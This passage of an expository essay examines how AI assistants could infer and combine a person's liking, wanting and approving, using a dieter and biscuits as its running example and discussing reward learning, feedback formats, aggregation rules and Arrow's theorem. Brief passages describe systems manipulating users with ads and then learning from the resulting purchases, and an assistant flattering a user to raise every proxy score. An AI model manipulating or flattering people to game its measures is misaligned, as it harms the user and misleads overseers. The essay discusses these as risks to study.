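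Any reward function R fits the dieter's policy π, because we can pair R with a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, which gives p(R) = π. Her behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out that she cares only about collecting stamps and is very bad at it.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Suppose the dieter eats biscuits when they are within reach but never goes out to buy any. The table gives five explanations that all predict exactly this behaviour.

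| Her reward function | Her planner | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Being slim matters more than eating biscuits | Competent, except that she gives in when biscuits are close | Keep biscuits out of reach |
| The exact negative of that | The exact negative of that planner | Put biscuits within reach |
| Zero for everything | Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
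| 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave her alone, since she never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her from doing everything she does |

The last three, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any pair that fits has to generate the dieter's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. A degenerate pair adds only a line or two to that program.

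The sensible explanation at the top of the table needs more detail, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias.

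Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the first explanation from the second. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R). Adding the two minus signs changes the explanation from one in which a woman wants to be slim to one in which she wants the opposite, but the predicted behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

These results assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a perverse language in which the results fail. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. Even if that claim is false, the tie between a reward function and its opposite would still be a serious problem. They also use an earlier theorem to show that the potential harm is large. Whatever policy an AI system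 follows, some reward function makes its regret (its shortfall from the best achievable result) at least half of the worst regret possible, and human behaviour alone cannot rule that function out.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. But one study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

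Examining how a person reaches a decision might help reveal their preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand. Bob could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing confidently. Alice may call because she wants the money and the cards suggest she will probably win, or because she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and his confidence suggests he will. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head, and knew what each part of it represented, could see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Berridge's dopamine experiments were a crude version of this kind of internal examination.

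This result does the most harm to attempts to infer what a person values from what she does, and less to the measurement of wanting. Wanting is only a pull, and if people always follow the strongest one, the fourth explanation in the table is correct and its reward function is a fair record of what the dieter wants. But that record only restates her behaviour, so it wouldn't tell the assistant whether she would want a new kind of sweet. The same method would also count a cigarette smoked automatically and the soldier's obedience as things people wanted. To exclude those cases, the assistant needs an assumption about which actions come from wanting, and it can't get that assumption from the actions.

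The assistant can also influence the behaviour it is trying to learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that people like the products. An assistant that left biscuits out every evening to see what the dieter did would have the same problem.

### Building in assumptions about mistakes

Researchers can respond by giving the system a model of the mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means a more impatient person.

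They imagined someone walking through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat, an example that also fits the dieter. Suppose a doughnut is worth 4 to her, lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 7, and k is 1. At the start, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The doughnut counts for 4/4 = 1 and the café for 7/6, or about 1.17, so she sets off for the café. The shortest route passes the shop. At its door, the doughnut counts for its full 4, while the café, still two steps away, counts for 7/3, or about 2.33, so she goes into the shop instead.

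Evans and colleagues call a walker "naive" if she fails to foresee this change of mind and "sophisticated" if she foresees it. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their system models many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own temptation and how randomly they act. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them would be most likely to walk as the observed person did. If the person heads for the café but ends up at the doughnut shop, the system infers that she either acts very randomly, or is naive and values the café more than the doughnut, though not by too much.

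In one test, a person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. When the researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent said she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

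They also tested how people explain single walks. One group of 120 had already seen the walker choose the café twice, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Smaller groups, of 31 and 40, wrote their own explanations without knowing anything about her preferences or beliefs. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, suggesting, for example, that she might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop or might have thought the second one was nicer. The model's three best explanations for each walk matched the participants'.

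The experiments show that a system can draw conclusions similar to those of human observers, but not that the conclusions are correct, because the walker was a drawing and had no preferences. Evans and colleagues name an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work. The 54 per cent is weak support even for agreement, since an even split falls within the margin of error.

The system escapes Armstrong and Mindermann's result only because its designers ruled out most planners beforehand. The list of possible people doesn't include anyone who consistently pursues the opposite of what she values. The system also treats the value a person assigns before discounting as her real preference, so whatever she chooses only because it is near counts as a mistake. Most people on a diet would probably agree, but this is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say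 is needed. Someone who thought the walker's choice at the shop door best reflected what she wants could use the same data to conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

A person may also choose badly because she is still learning what is good. If the dieter has just moved to a new town, her lunches in the first month may reflect her ignorance as much as her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer a person's reward function while she is still learning to pursue it. In one version, the average gap between her performance and that of the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In another, she eventually chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always. They prove guarantees for several ways of inferring her preferences in these settings, and show that no guarantee is possible in other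 cases.

### Asking what someone approves of

Approval ratings look easier to collect, since the assistant can just ask the dieter for them. But it has to assume that she knows what she approves of, answers honestly and uses the numbers consistently.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A dieter might swear off all sugar, for example, because her doctor is in the room. Letting people answer in private works if they have honest opinions that they hide in company. But if Byrnes is right about where approval comes from, the doctor's presence might change what the dieter approves of as well as what she says. Her private answer would then be different but not obviously truer, because she may start thinking about her friends instead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions affects how people judge their own values.

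People also divide up a rating scale unevenly. Suppose the dieter's underlying approval runs from 0 to 10, and she gives four stars out of five to anything between 5 and 9. States at 5.5 and 8.5 both get four stars, while a state at 8.9 gets four and one at 9.1 gets five. An assistant that read the stars as equal steps in approval would miss the large difference and exaggerate the small one.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, handle this by learning where the boundaries lie. In their model the probability that someone gives rating k to a sequence of behaviour is

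P(k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

where R is the underlying value of the sequence, ψₖ₋₁ and ψₖ are the boundaries on either side of rating k, and F is an S-shaped curve that allows for some randomness in her judgement. The boundaries can be any distance apart. This recovers the order of her ratings without pretending that each star is worth the same, but it needs enough ratings to locate the boundaries, and another person's boundaries may be elsewhere.

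People also tend to rate things relative to their expectations, according to research cited in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). After eating two biscuits, the dieter may rate the evening highly if she expected to finish the packet, but poorly if she expected to eat none. The assistant would have to know her expectation to infer what she thinks of the biscuits from her rating.

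### What feedback on AI systems measures

Developers train AI systems mostly on data from outside these three procedures, such as pairwise comparisons by RLHF raters and users' thumbs-up clicks or written critiques. It isn't obvious which type of preference each kind of feedback measures.

A pairwise comparison probably comes closest to measuring approval when the rater stops to think. If she is following a developer's guidelines, though, she may be reporting what the developer approves of. If she picks quickly, she may choose the answer that was more pleasant to read. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. It takes almost no effort, and on Alexander's theory easy actions tend to express approval. But a user could also click it because an answer flattered her, and if she doesn't click, she may have disliked the answer or just closed the window.

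A written critique is the best evidence of approving, because it takes effort and usually contains reasons. It is also the only one of the three kinds of feedback in which a user can name the type of preference herself, for instance by writing that she enjoyed an answer but wishes it had made her do the exercise. None of the three provides much evidence of wanting. Whether she opens the app again at midnight would be better evidence, though it has all the problems of inferring wanting from behaviour. Feedback she gives a week later, once she knows how the advice turned out, may differ from all of these.

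Research on combining feedback formats has focused on how much each format helps a system learn. Metz and colleagues compared six formats: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for a whole class of similar situations) and comparisons between two such descriptions. They used ten simulated tasks, six in which a body had to walk, run, hop or swim, three with driving and one with a robot arm. For each format, they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback from a known reward function, trained a reward model on that feedback, and then used the reward model to train an agent.

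Other formats matched or beat comparisons, the format that dominates RLHF, across the tasks, and the two kinds of description generally did best. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, reward models learned from descriptions also lost less accuracy than those learned from ratings and comparisons. Averaging the reward models from all six formats worked as well as the best single format on one running task, but no better than a typical format on a walking task.

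They found that how closely a learned reward function matched the true one was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. On a task with a humanoid body, agents came close to expert performance using reward functions that correlated poorly with the true one. On a task with a four-legged body, agents did badly even though the correlation was high. So checking a person's measured preferences against her true ones may not show how well an assistant that relies on those measurements would serve her.

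MAVRL assumes a single hidden reward function and gives each feedback format its own model of how a person with that reward function would respond. Unlike averaging separate reward models, this accounts for how each format works. Baur and colleagues applied MAVRL to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor interrupts an agent whose behaviour has become unacceptable. The table lists what they found each format reveals, and adds the preference type it seems to resemble most.

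| Format | What it reveals | What it leaves open | Nearest preference type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The reward along the route the expert takes | Everywhere the expert doesn't go | Wanting, mixed with skill |
| Comparisons | Something about a wide range of situations | Can overrate places that agents merely pass through often | Approving, or liking if the rater is quick |
| Ratings | Where the goal is | The value of what surrounds it | Approving |
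| Stops | What to avoid | What to do instead | Disapproving, or fear |

Combining all four feedback formats gave the best or nearly the best performance on four of six tasks. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the best achievable, demonstrations alone scored 95 on a small grid with sparse rewards, and adding stops raised the score to 100. Part of the gain came from having more data. When Baur and colleagues held total feedback fixed, a single informative format often beat a mixture on the grids, but mixtures matched or beat the best single format on the continuous control tasks.

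They also corrupted one format at a time, for example by adding noise to the ratings or by making the simulated person less reliable than the system assumed. The system using all four formats kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. Systems that used only the corrupted format fell to as little as 10 per cent. When demonstrations were corrupted, the combined system kept only 38 to 50 per cent.

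Both studies simulated all their feedback, and Baur and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be biased, inconsistent or sensitive to context. A deeper problem for preference types is that every piece of simulated feedback came from one reward function. The experiments therefore test whether several imperfect reports of the same thing can correct one another, but liking, wanting and approving may not be reports of the same thing. If the dieter keeps eating biscuits and also stops her assistant from buying more, MAVRL would fit the single reward function that best explains both and treat the rest as noise. A system that can discount a corrupted signal might discount a sincere objection in the same way. In the corruption tests, the combined system depended most on demonstrations, and if that pattern carried over, her eating would count for more than her objection.

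*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes three ways to use several formats together. Developers can convert them all into one format, treat them as evidence of a common hidden cause, as MAVRL does, or use each for a separate purpose, such as learning the objective from one and safety constraints from another. The third way fits preference types best, since an assistant could learn from the dieter's face what she enjoys and from her instructions what it must not buy, though it would still have to decide which format to use for each purpose.

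## Combining the types into one reward function

An assistant deciding what to do about the biscuits may have three scores for every state of the living room, but it can take only one action. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots therefore propose an aggregation rule, a formula that combines a state's scores for liking (L), wanting (W) and approving (A) into a single score (R). The assistant then tries to bring about states with a high R.

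They drew three requirements for a good formula from fields that already combine preferences, though mostly those of different people.

- Unanimity, from welfare economics: if one state beats another on all three types, it must also have the higher R.
- Veto, from constitutional law: approving, or a set of values that the person lays down in advance, can block a state however well it scores otherwise.
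- Inequality-aversion, also from welfare economics: the three scores should stay within a certain range of one another, so a state loses marks if it suits one type at great cost to another.

They also consider a ban on dictatorship, an idea from voting theory that is opposite in spirit to a veto. They think a rule can respect both if the veto applies only sometimes, and they give some examples of such rules.

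- Single type: R = W, as a description of how people act, or R = A, as a view of how they should.
- Squared shortfall: R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)². Each type costs the state marks for falling short of 100, and a shortfall twice as large costs four times as much.
- Thresholds: if the lowest of the three scores is below −5, R is that lowest score. Otherwise, if A is below 0, R is A. Otherwise R is the average of the three.

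### Three evenings with a packet of biscuits

Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots apply the rules to a dieter who sees sugar and eats it, sees it and abstains, or never sees it. They report which state ranks highest under each rule but give no scores, so the scores below are only illustrative.

| State | L | W | A | Wanting alone | Squared shortfall | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the biscuits and eats them | 8 | 9 | −7 | 9 | −28,194 | −7 |
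| She sees them and abstains | −6 | −8 | 6 | −8 | −31,736 | −8 |
| She never sees them | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −29,025 | 1.67 |

Eating wins under wanting alone and under squared shortfall. Under the threshold rule, eating and abstaining each have a score below −5, which becomes the option's overall score. Never seeing the biscuits passes both thresholds, so it gets the average of its scores and wins. The proposal reports the same winners.

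If the reward function counts only approving, yet another outcome scores highest. The dieter approves slightly more of resisting biscuits than of never encountering any, so an assistant that maximised her approval would leave the packet in plain view to give her the chance to resist.

The threshold rule seems sensible here only because she has the option of never seeing the biscuits. If they are already on the table, eating scores −7 and abstaining −8, so the rule favours eating even though she disapproves of it. This happens because the lowest-score stage gives every type a veto, and the pull towards the biscuits counts against abstaining slightly more than her disapproval counts against eating.

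### Whether the rules meet the requirements

According to the proposal, a single type satisfies unanimity and veto, squared shortfall satisfies unanimity and inequality-aversion, and the threshold rule satisfies all three properties. Each of these claims needs some correction.

Approving alone does give approving a veto. Wanting alone doesn't, since eating gets its full 9 whatever she thinks of it.

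Squared shortfall satisfies unanimity only while scores stay at or below 100. A state with 110 on every type loses to a state with 100 on every type, because the formula penalises distance from 100 in both directions. A scale that stops at 100 would solve this. The rule's aversion to inequality is genuine but very weak for scores like the dieter's, as multiplying out one term shows:

−(100 − x)² = −10,000 + 200x − x²

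For scores within 10 of zero, x² is small compared with 200x. The dieter's scores for eating add up to 10, which adds 2,000 marks, and their squares subtract only 194. The scores for never seeing the biscuits add up to 5, which adds 1,000, and their squares subtract 25. So the rule does little more than add up the scores. If the target were 10 instead of 100, eating would score −294 and never seeing the biscuits −225, so never seeing them would win instead. The proposal gives no reason for choosing 100.

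The threshold rule violates unanimity, because it can rank a state below another that is worse on every type. Suppose one state scores −4, −4 and 0.5, and another scores −4.5, −4.5 and −1, with the approving score last. The first state's approving score is above zero, so its reward is its average, −2.5. The second state's reward is its approving score, −1, which is higher. A small rise in approval can therefore lower R, because it moves the state from a stage where mild displeasure is ignored to one where it counts. The average at that later stage can't fall below −10/3, so adding 10/3 to it would repair the rule. Never seeing the biscuits would still score highest of the three evenings.

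The threshold rule protects each type from a very bad result but otherwise does not penalize unequal scores. A state with scores of 30, −4 and 1 averages 9, so it beats a state that scores 8 on every type.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots say that the three reward functions should be renormalised to make them comparable, but they don't say how. The choice of method can change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant doubles every approving score, so that −7, 6 and 5 become −14, 12 and 10. The dieter's opinions haven't changed, but under squared shortfall, eating now scores −29,741 and never seeing the biscuits scores −28,100, so the assistant hides the packet instead of opening it. Stretching the approving scale by about 34 per cent is enough to cause this switch.

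An obvious remedy is to rescale each type so that its worst state gets 0 and its best gets 1, but the ranking of two states can then depend on which other states are on the list. When the assistant adds the three rescaled scores, eating gets 2 and never seeing the biscuits gets 1.82. If the list also includes an evening with her sister, with a liking score of 22 and 5 on the other two types, the range for liking doubles and the pleasure of biscuits counts for half as much. Eating drops to 1.5 and never seeing the biscuits only to 1.61, so the assistant should now choose the latter, even on evenings when her sister isn't there.

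Equalising the ranges is also a moral choice, because it gives the gap between the dieter's worst and best pleasures the same weight as the gap between what she most condemns and what she most admires. That could be badly wrong for someone with mild pleasures and strong convictions.

A commenter on the proposal remarked that everything becomes comparable once we look at how much it affects decisions. That provides a common unit, but it inherently favours wanting. When an addict complains that a craving overpowers his judgement, this measure gives the craving more weight than the judgement because the craving affects his decisions more.

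The proposal also suggests weighting each type by how accurately the assistant can measure it. But the types may not all measure the same quantity, and this weighting would let wanting dominate just because counting biscuits is easier than interpreting smiles. Two further suggestions are to ask the person how much each type should count, and to fit the rule to a more complete measure, such as satisfaction in hindsight.

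### Arrow's theorem inside one person

An assistant could try to avoid scales by using only the ranking of the options under each type and counting each ranking as a vote. Suppose the dieter could have cake at a café across town, the biscuits in front of her, or an apple from the bowl.

| Type | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Cake | Biscuits | Apple |
| Wanting | Biscuits | Apple | Cake |
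| Approving | Apple | Cake | Biscuits |

Suppose an assistant is choosing whether to serve a woman cake, biscuits or an apple. She enjoys cake most, but nothing in the room reminds her of it, so she doesn't feel drawn to it. She thinks better of cake than of biscuits because she would have to walk to get it. Two of her three types of preference rank cake above biscuits, two rank biscuits above the apple, and two rank the apple above cake, so whichever food the assistant serves, a majority of the types rank another one higher.

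The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that even a single person who judges by numerous criteria can be expected to have circular preferences. Two criteria are enough, as with the coffee drinker's sugar intake and taste, and the psychologist Amos Tversky described a similar case with job applicants who vary in intelligence and experience. It is less clear how often real people have such preferences. Psychologists who re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies concluded that unambiguous evidence of them was still lacking.

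A different voting rule might avoid the cycle, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule of this kind has some serious fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains his result for groups of people, and notes that the theorem holds whatever its terms stand for. With types in place of people, his five conditions are:

- the rule works for any rankings the types might have
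- it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle
- if every type ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking
- no type is a dictator, meaning that its strict preferences always prevail
- the combined ranking of two options depends only on how the types rank those two

If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. An assistant that sees only rankings therefore has to drop at least one, and the effects of doing so look different when it combines one person's preferences than when it combines those of a country's citizens.

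Dictatorship in Arrow's sense is much easier to accept among one person's preference types than among citizens, because citizens have a claim to be heard and it isn't obvious that cravings do. For example, a rule under which approving decides and liking breaks ties is a dictatorship, but many dieters would accept it. The objections to it are practical, such as that a dieter may approve of something only because her friends do.

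Sometimes the first condition is unnecessary because the types can't disagree in every possible way. Suppose the only question is how many biscuits to put out. The dieter would enjoy two most, feels most drawn to a plate of six, and approves most of none. Each type ranks a number lower the further it is from that type's favourite, in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting on such rankings produces no cycle and the middle favourite wins. Here the three types are the voters, so the assistant puts out two biscuits. This works when the options differ only in amount, but cake, biscuits and an apple differ in several ways at once, so they may not fall in any such order.

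Giving up the last condition allows a Borda count, in which each option gets points for its position in each type's ranking. With three options, a first place earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1, so the cake, biscuits and apple tie on 6 each. If a second brand of biscuits is added and every type ranks it just below the first, a first place earns 4 points, and the original biscuits get 9, the cake 8, the apple 7 and the new brand 6. Adding the new brand makes the original biscuits win and puts the cake ahead of the apple, although no type has changed how it ranks the original three options.

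Developers may be using this rule without having chosen it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward learning from pairwise comparisons, given unlimited data and a fully flexible reward function, ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. An answer's score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The duplicate-biscuit problem is serious here because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues are concerned with raters who disagree with one another, but the same mathematics would apply to one rater who follows her liking on some occasions and her approval on others. Training a reward model on her comparisons would then resolve conflicts between the two by Borda score, a voting rule she never saw.

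Weakening the second condition doesn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the combined ranking has to be consistent only about strict preferences, and not about ties, every remaining rule is an oligarchy, in which some group of types decides the ranking when they all agree, and any one of them can block a preference opposite to its own. If the group includes all three types, the assistant gets clear guidance when they agree and a tie when they don't, so the rule doesn't help with the disagreements it was needed to resolve.

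The remaining way around Arrow's theorem is to collect grades instead of rankings. If each type grades the options on a shared scale, say from terrible to excellent, and the number of types is odd, then ranking the options by their middle grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The grades needn't measure exact amounts, but "good" has to mean the same for pleasure as for approval, so the problem of the common scale returns in a milder form. The middle scores for the dieter's three evenings are 8 for eating, −6 for abstaining and 0 for never seeing the biscuits. Doubling the approving scale leaves all three unchanged, which is an improvement on squared shortfall, because the rule ignores how extreme the other scores are. For the same reason, however, eating would still win if her approval of it were −700.

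### Measuring how much each difference matters

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that AI developers need data on the strength of preferences as well as their order. Their result fits preference types better than Arrow's does because it concerns the preferences of a single agent, in their case the developer, and involves no compromise between people.

The proof uses two language models that differ on only two prompts, where the first model gives the better answer to one prompt and the second model gives the better answer to the other. Two developers could agree about which answer is better in both cases but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they would prefer different models. Since their comparisons of answers are identical, any method that learns only from those comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice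 for one of them. The same argument works with types in place of prompts. Two women could rank biscuits and abstinence identically on liking, wanting and approving but differ in how much they care about pleasure, so an assistant that has only their rankings cannot serve both.

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference by asking five labellers the most they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. They collected over 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing the better answer. One can divide each labeller's figures by their standard deviation to allow for people who name large sums for everything.

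In one experiment, the labellers compared whole models that differed on only three prompts, so that the researchers could check a training method's choice against the labellers'. Direct preference optimisation, which uses only the order of the answers, chose the preferred model 83 per cent of the time, and a version that also used the payments chose it 90 per cent of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the standard method chose the preferred model 33 per cent of the time and the version with payments 92 per cent.

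The gains were smaller in realistic training. The two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, 51.1 and 51.6 per cent of the time. Weighted by what labellers would pay, the figures were 52.8 and 56.7 per cent, as one would expect because the second method prioritises cases where the payments are large. The second method did worse on style. The payments were also hypothetical, and labellers agreed only about 67 per cent of the time on a small set that several of them judged.

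Putting a price on the dieter's pleasure and her principles would express them in the same unit, but it wouldn't necessarily reconcile them. She might pay three pounds for a slice of cake at ten in the evening, then five pounds for a lock on the cupboard the next morning. Each figure mixes liking, wanting and approving in proportions that depend on when the assistant asks. To price each type separately, the assistant would have to ask her what the pleasure alone is worth to her, and she probably couldn't say.

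### Leaving the conflict open

The assistant can delay reducing everything to one score. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots suggest that when the types conflict, it could ask the person for confirmation or help her think the matter through, for example by debating it with her. One commenter asked whether an AI that found such a conflict should stop and report it or combine the preferences anyway.

Stopping every time would be intolerable, since the dieter is in conflict most evenings. Asking her isn't neutral either, because if Alexander is right that talk mostly expresses approval, an assistant that settles every conflict by asking will mostly let approval decide. It might do better to ask in the morning about a general policy for biscuits, and to ask again only if something important changes.

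The assistant also has to act while it waits for an answer. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies an agent in this position. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from her words infers with confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her behaviour infers with equal confidence that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong.

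The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods, but here that can go badly wrong. Suppose Alice's words have a likelihood of 0.95 if she wants toast, 0.049 if she wants pasta and 0.001 if she wants cake. Her behaviour has a likelihood of 0.95 if she wants cake, 0.049 if she wants pasta and 0.001 if she wants toast. If all three were equally probable beforehand, multiplying the likelihoods gives pasta a probability of 56 per cent. Pasta comes out ahead, though neither source gives much reason to believe in it, because each source almost rules out the option that the other most strongly supports.

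Adding the two reward functions is simpler. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi suggests that, if the functions are correct, maximising a fixed weighted sum of them leads to outcomes that can't be improved for one party without harming another. But a sum hides disagreement between the functions. In another of the paper's examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight, though she has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. The reward function based on her statement treats an hour as nine times as bad as a dollar, and the one based on her purchases does the reverse. Their sum gives hours and dollars equal weight, so an assistant that used it would book the five-hour flight without asking her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think it should keep all four flights as options and check with her.

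They want the agent to hold a range of possible reward functions, and they set out four things this range should do:

1. include functions that take the weight of each feature from either source, in case each source is wrong about different features
2. include the trade-offs that lie between the two sources
3. respect any behaviour on which the sources agree
4. give the behaviour that each source favours about equal weight

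No method they tried does all of this fully. Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates an agent that sometimes follows one source and sometimes the other, in varying proportions. It then uses IRL to find reward functions that would explain the agent's behaviour under each mixture. They prove that following any of these functions serves Alice at least as well as following the worse of the two original sources.

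They tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen where an agent can irreversibly turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or toast. The agent avoids actions that would reduce what it could later achieve under the reward functions it still considers possible. If one source rewards only cake and the other only toast, it should make the dough, which can become either, and then pause. Their method, and a variant that allows for errors in individual features, were the least likely to let the source with larger reward values fully determine the agent's behaviour, but they occasionally led the agent to do nothing.

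In a harder version, both sources also gave a small reward for pasta, which uses flour directly. If each source is right about what it ranks highest, the agent should still make dough. If both are wrong about that, Alice may want pasta, and the agent should leave the flour as it is. Methods that handled one of these cases well failed the other, so someone has to decide how far to trust the sources before choosing a method.

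For the dieter, this kind of caution might mean putting the biscuits on a high shelf, where she can still get them, instead of binning or serving them. The analogy is limited because Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume, as MAVRL does, that one true reward function lies behind the conflicting sources. If the dieter's types really disagree, more evidence would only confirm the conflict, and the assistant would be waiting for a decision she hasn't yet made.

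One could also try to reason with contradictory preferences without first resolving them. Suppose someone wants a painting in her office but also wants the wall bare. Standard logic would then imply that she prefers to kill a puppy. If she prefers a painting, it follows that she either prefers a painting or prefers to kill a puppy. But she also prefers no painting, and it is natural to assume this means she doesn't prefer a painting, which leaves only the second option.

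The usual way to stop a contradiction from implying every conclusion is to drop the general rule that "P or Q" and "not P" together imply Q. The inference can still be used where no contradiction is involved. Preference types make this change mostly unnecessary. "She wants biscuits" and "she approves of having none" don't contradict each other, because wanting and approving are different relations. The modified logic would be useful for conflicts within one type, as when people see happiness as a goal but also think they don't deserve it. Even then, it only prevents absurd conclusions and doesn't determine how to act on the conflicting preferences.

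### Whether more measures make the target harder to game

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once someone makes it a target. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots claim that adding proxies for a person's true happiness weakens this effect, because when the proxies conflict in some state, an AI can treat that state as one it may have measured wrongly.

That is sound if the proxies fail for different reasons. If each of three measures wrongly gives a bad state a high score one time in ten, and the errors are independent, all three go wrong together one time in a thousand. If the errors have a common cause, all three could go wrong together as often as one time in ten. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a related result, that two sources of data together narrow down a reward function further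 than either does alone if each can resolve an ambiguity that the other can't. It adds that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within a fixed environment, and recommends collecting data in several environments. Watching the dieter at work and on holiday might therefore teach the assistant more than adding a fourth measure at home.

Optimisation makes the problem worse, because an AI that searches for states where every proxy is high will also find those where every proxy is wrong. Flattery could make a user smile, come back and rate the assistant highly without doing her any good. The proxies would then agree, so the assistant would have no sign that anything needed checking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept the same risk in their own setting, where a method that follows the sources when they agree will adopt a bad behaviour that scores well under both.

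If R is a sum or an average, an AI can raise it by inflating whichever measure is easiest to manipulate. For example, if a faulty expression classifier reports a liking score of 300, a state would get an R of 100 under the threshold rule, even if wanting and approving are both 0. That fault might never have mattered if R had used one well-chosen measure, so adding a proxy can create a new weakness. Taking the lowest score is much harder to exploit because the AI has to inflate every measure at once, but it lets one faulty measure block a good state.

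The claim about detecting errors is more convincing. But the dieter's scores can disagree even when the AI has read her correctly, so an AI that suspected an error at every disagreement would keep recalibrating its camera unnecessarily.

### Whether a realistic rule would keep the three types

The commenter who proposed effects on decisions as the common unit objected more broadly that the types have to be combined into one decision anyway. In their view, the rule for combining them is likely to be very complicated and to depend on things unrelated to the division into three. The dieter's approval might deserve much more weight when it rests on a blood test than when it rests on a magazine article, and her enjoyment might count for more on her birthday. In a rule with this much detail, liking, wanting and approving are three inputs among hundreds, and a system that learned the rule from data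 might not use them at all.

The same commenter suggested that most value-learning methods start from a set of examples, and wondered what would happen if those examples came only from approving. The resulting AI might give too little weight to pleasure and desire, or it might be fine, because people wouldn't approve of a life without them. The dieter's scores are a mild reason for concern, because approval alone would have her sitting in front of the biscuits and resisting.

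In the discussion under *The heterogeneity of human value types*, a reader raised a similar worry, arguing that it radically overestimates programmers to expect them to study the ways of interpreting human behaviour and design a representation for each by hand. The post's author replied that there would indeed be no point in labelling one value a religious taboo and another a food preference unless the label changed the computation.

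The rules in the 2018 proposal do poorly on that test. Squared shortfall gives the same R if liking and approving swap scores, so the labels don't affect it. The threshold rule uses them only in its middle stage. The labels could be more useful outside the formula, in choosing what to do about a bad score. If the dieter doesn't enjoy what she is eating, the assistant can look for something tastier. If she disapproves of it, the assistant can ask her why. If she craves it and wishes she didn't, the assistant can move the packet out of sight.

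## Partial preferences and preferences about preferences

The dieter may wish that she didn't crave biscuits. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how much each should count. She is ranking one set of cravings above another, rather than ranking biscuits against apples. None of her three scores measures this, since she could disapprove of eating a biscuit and still be glad of a craving that gives her something to resist.

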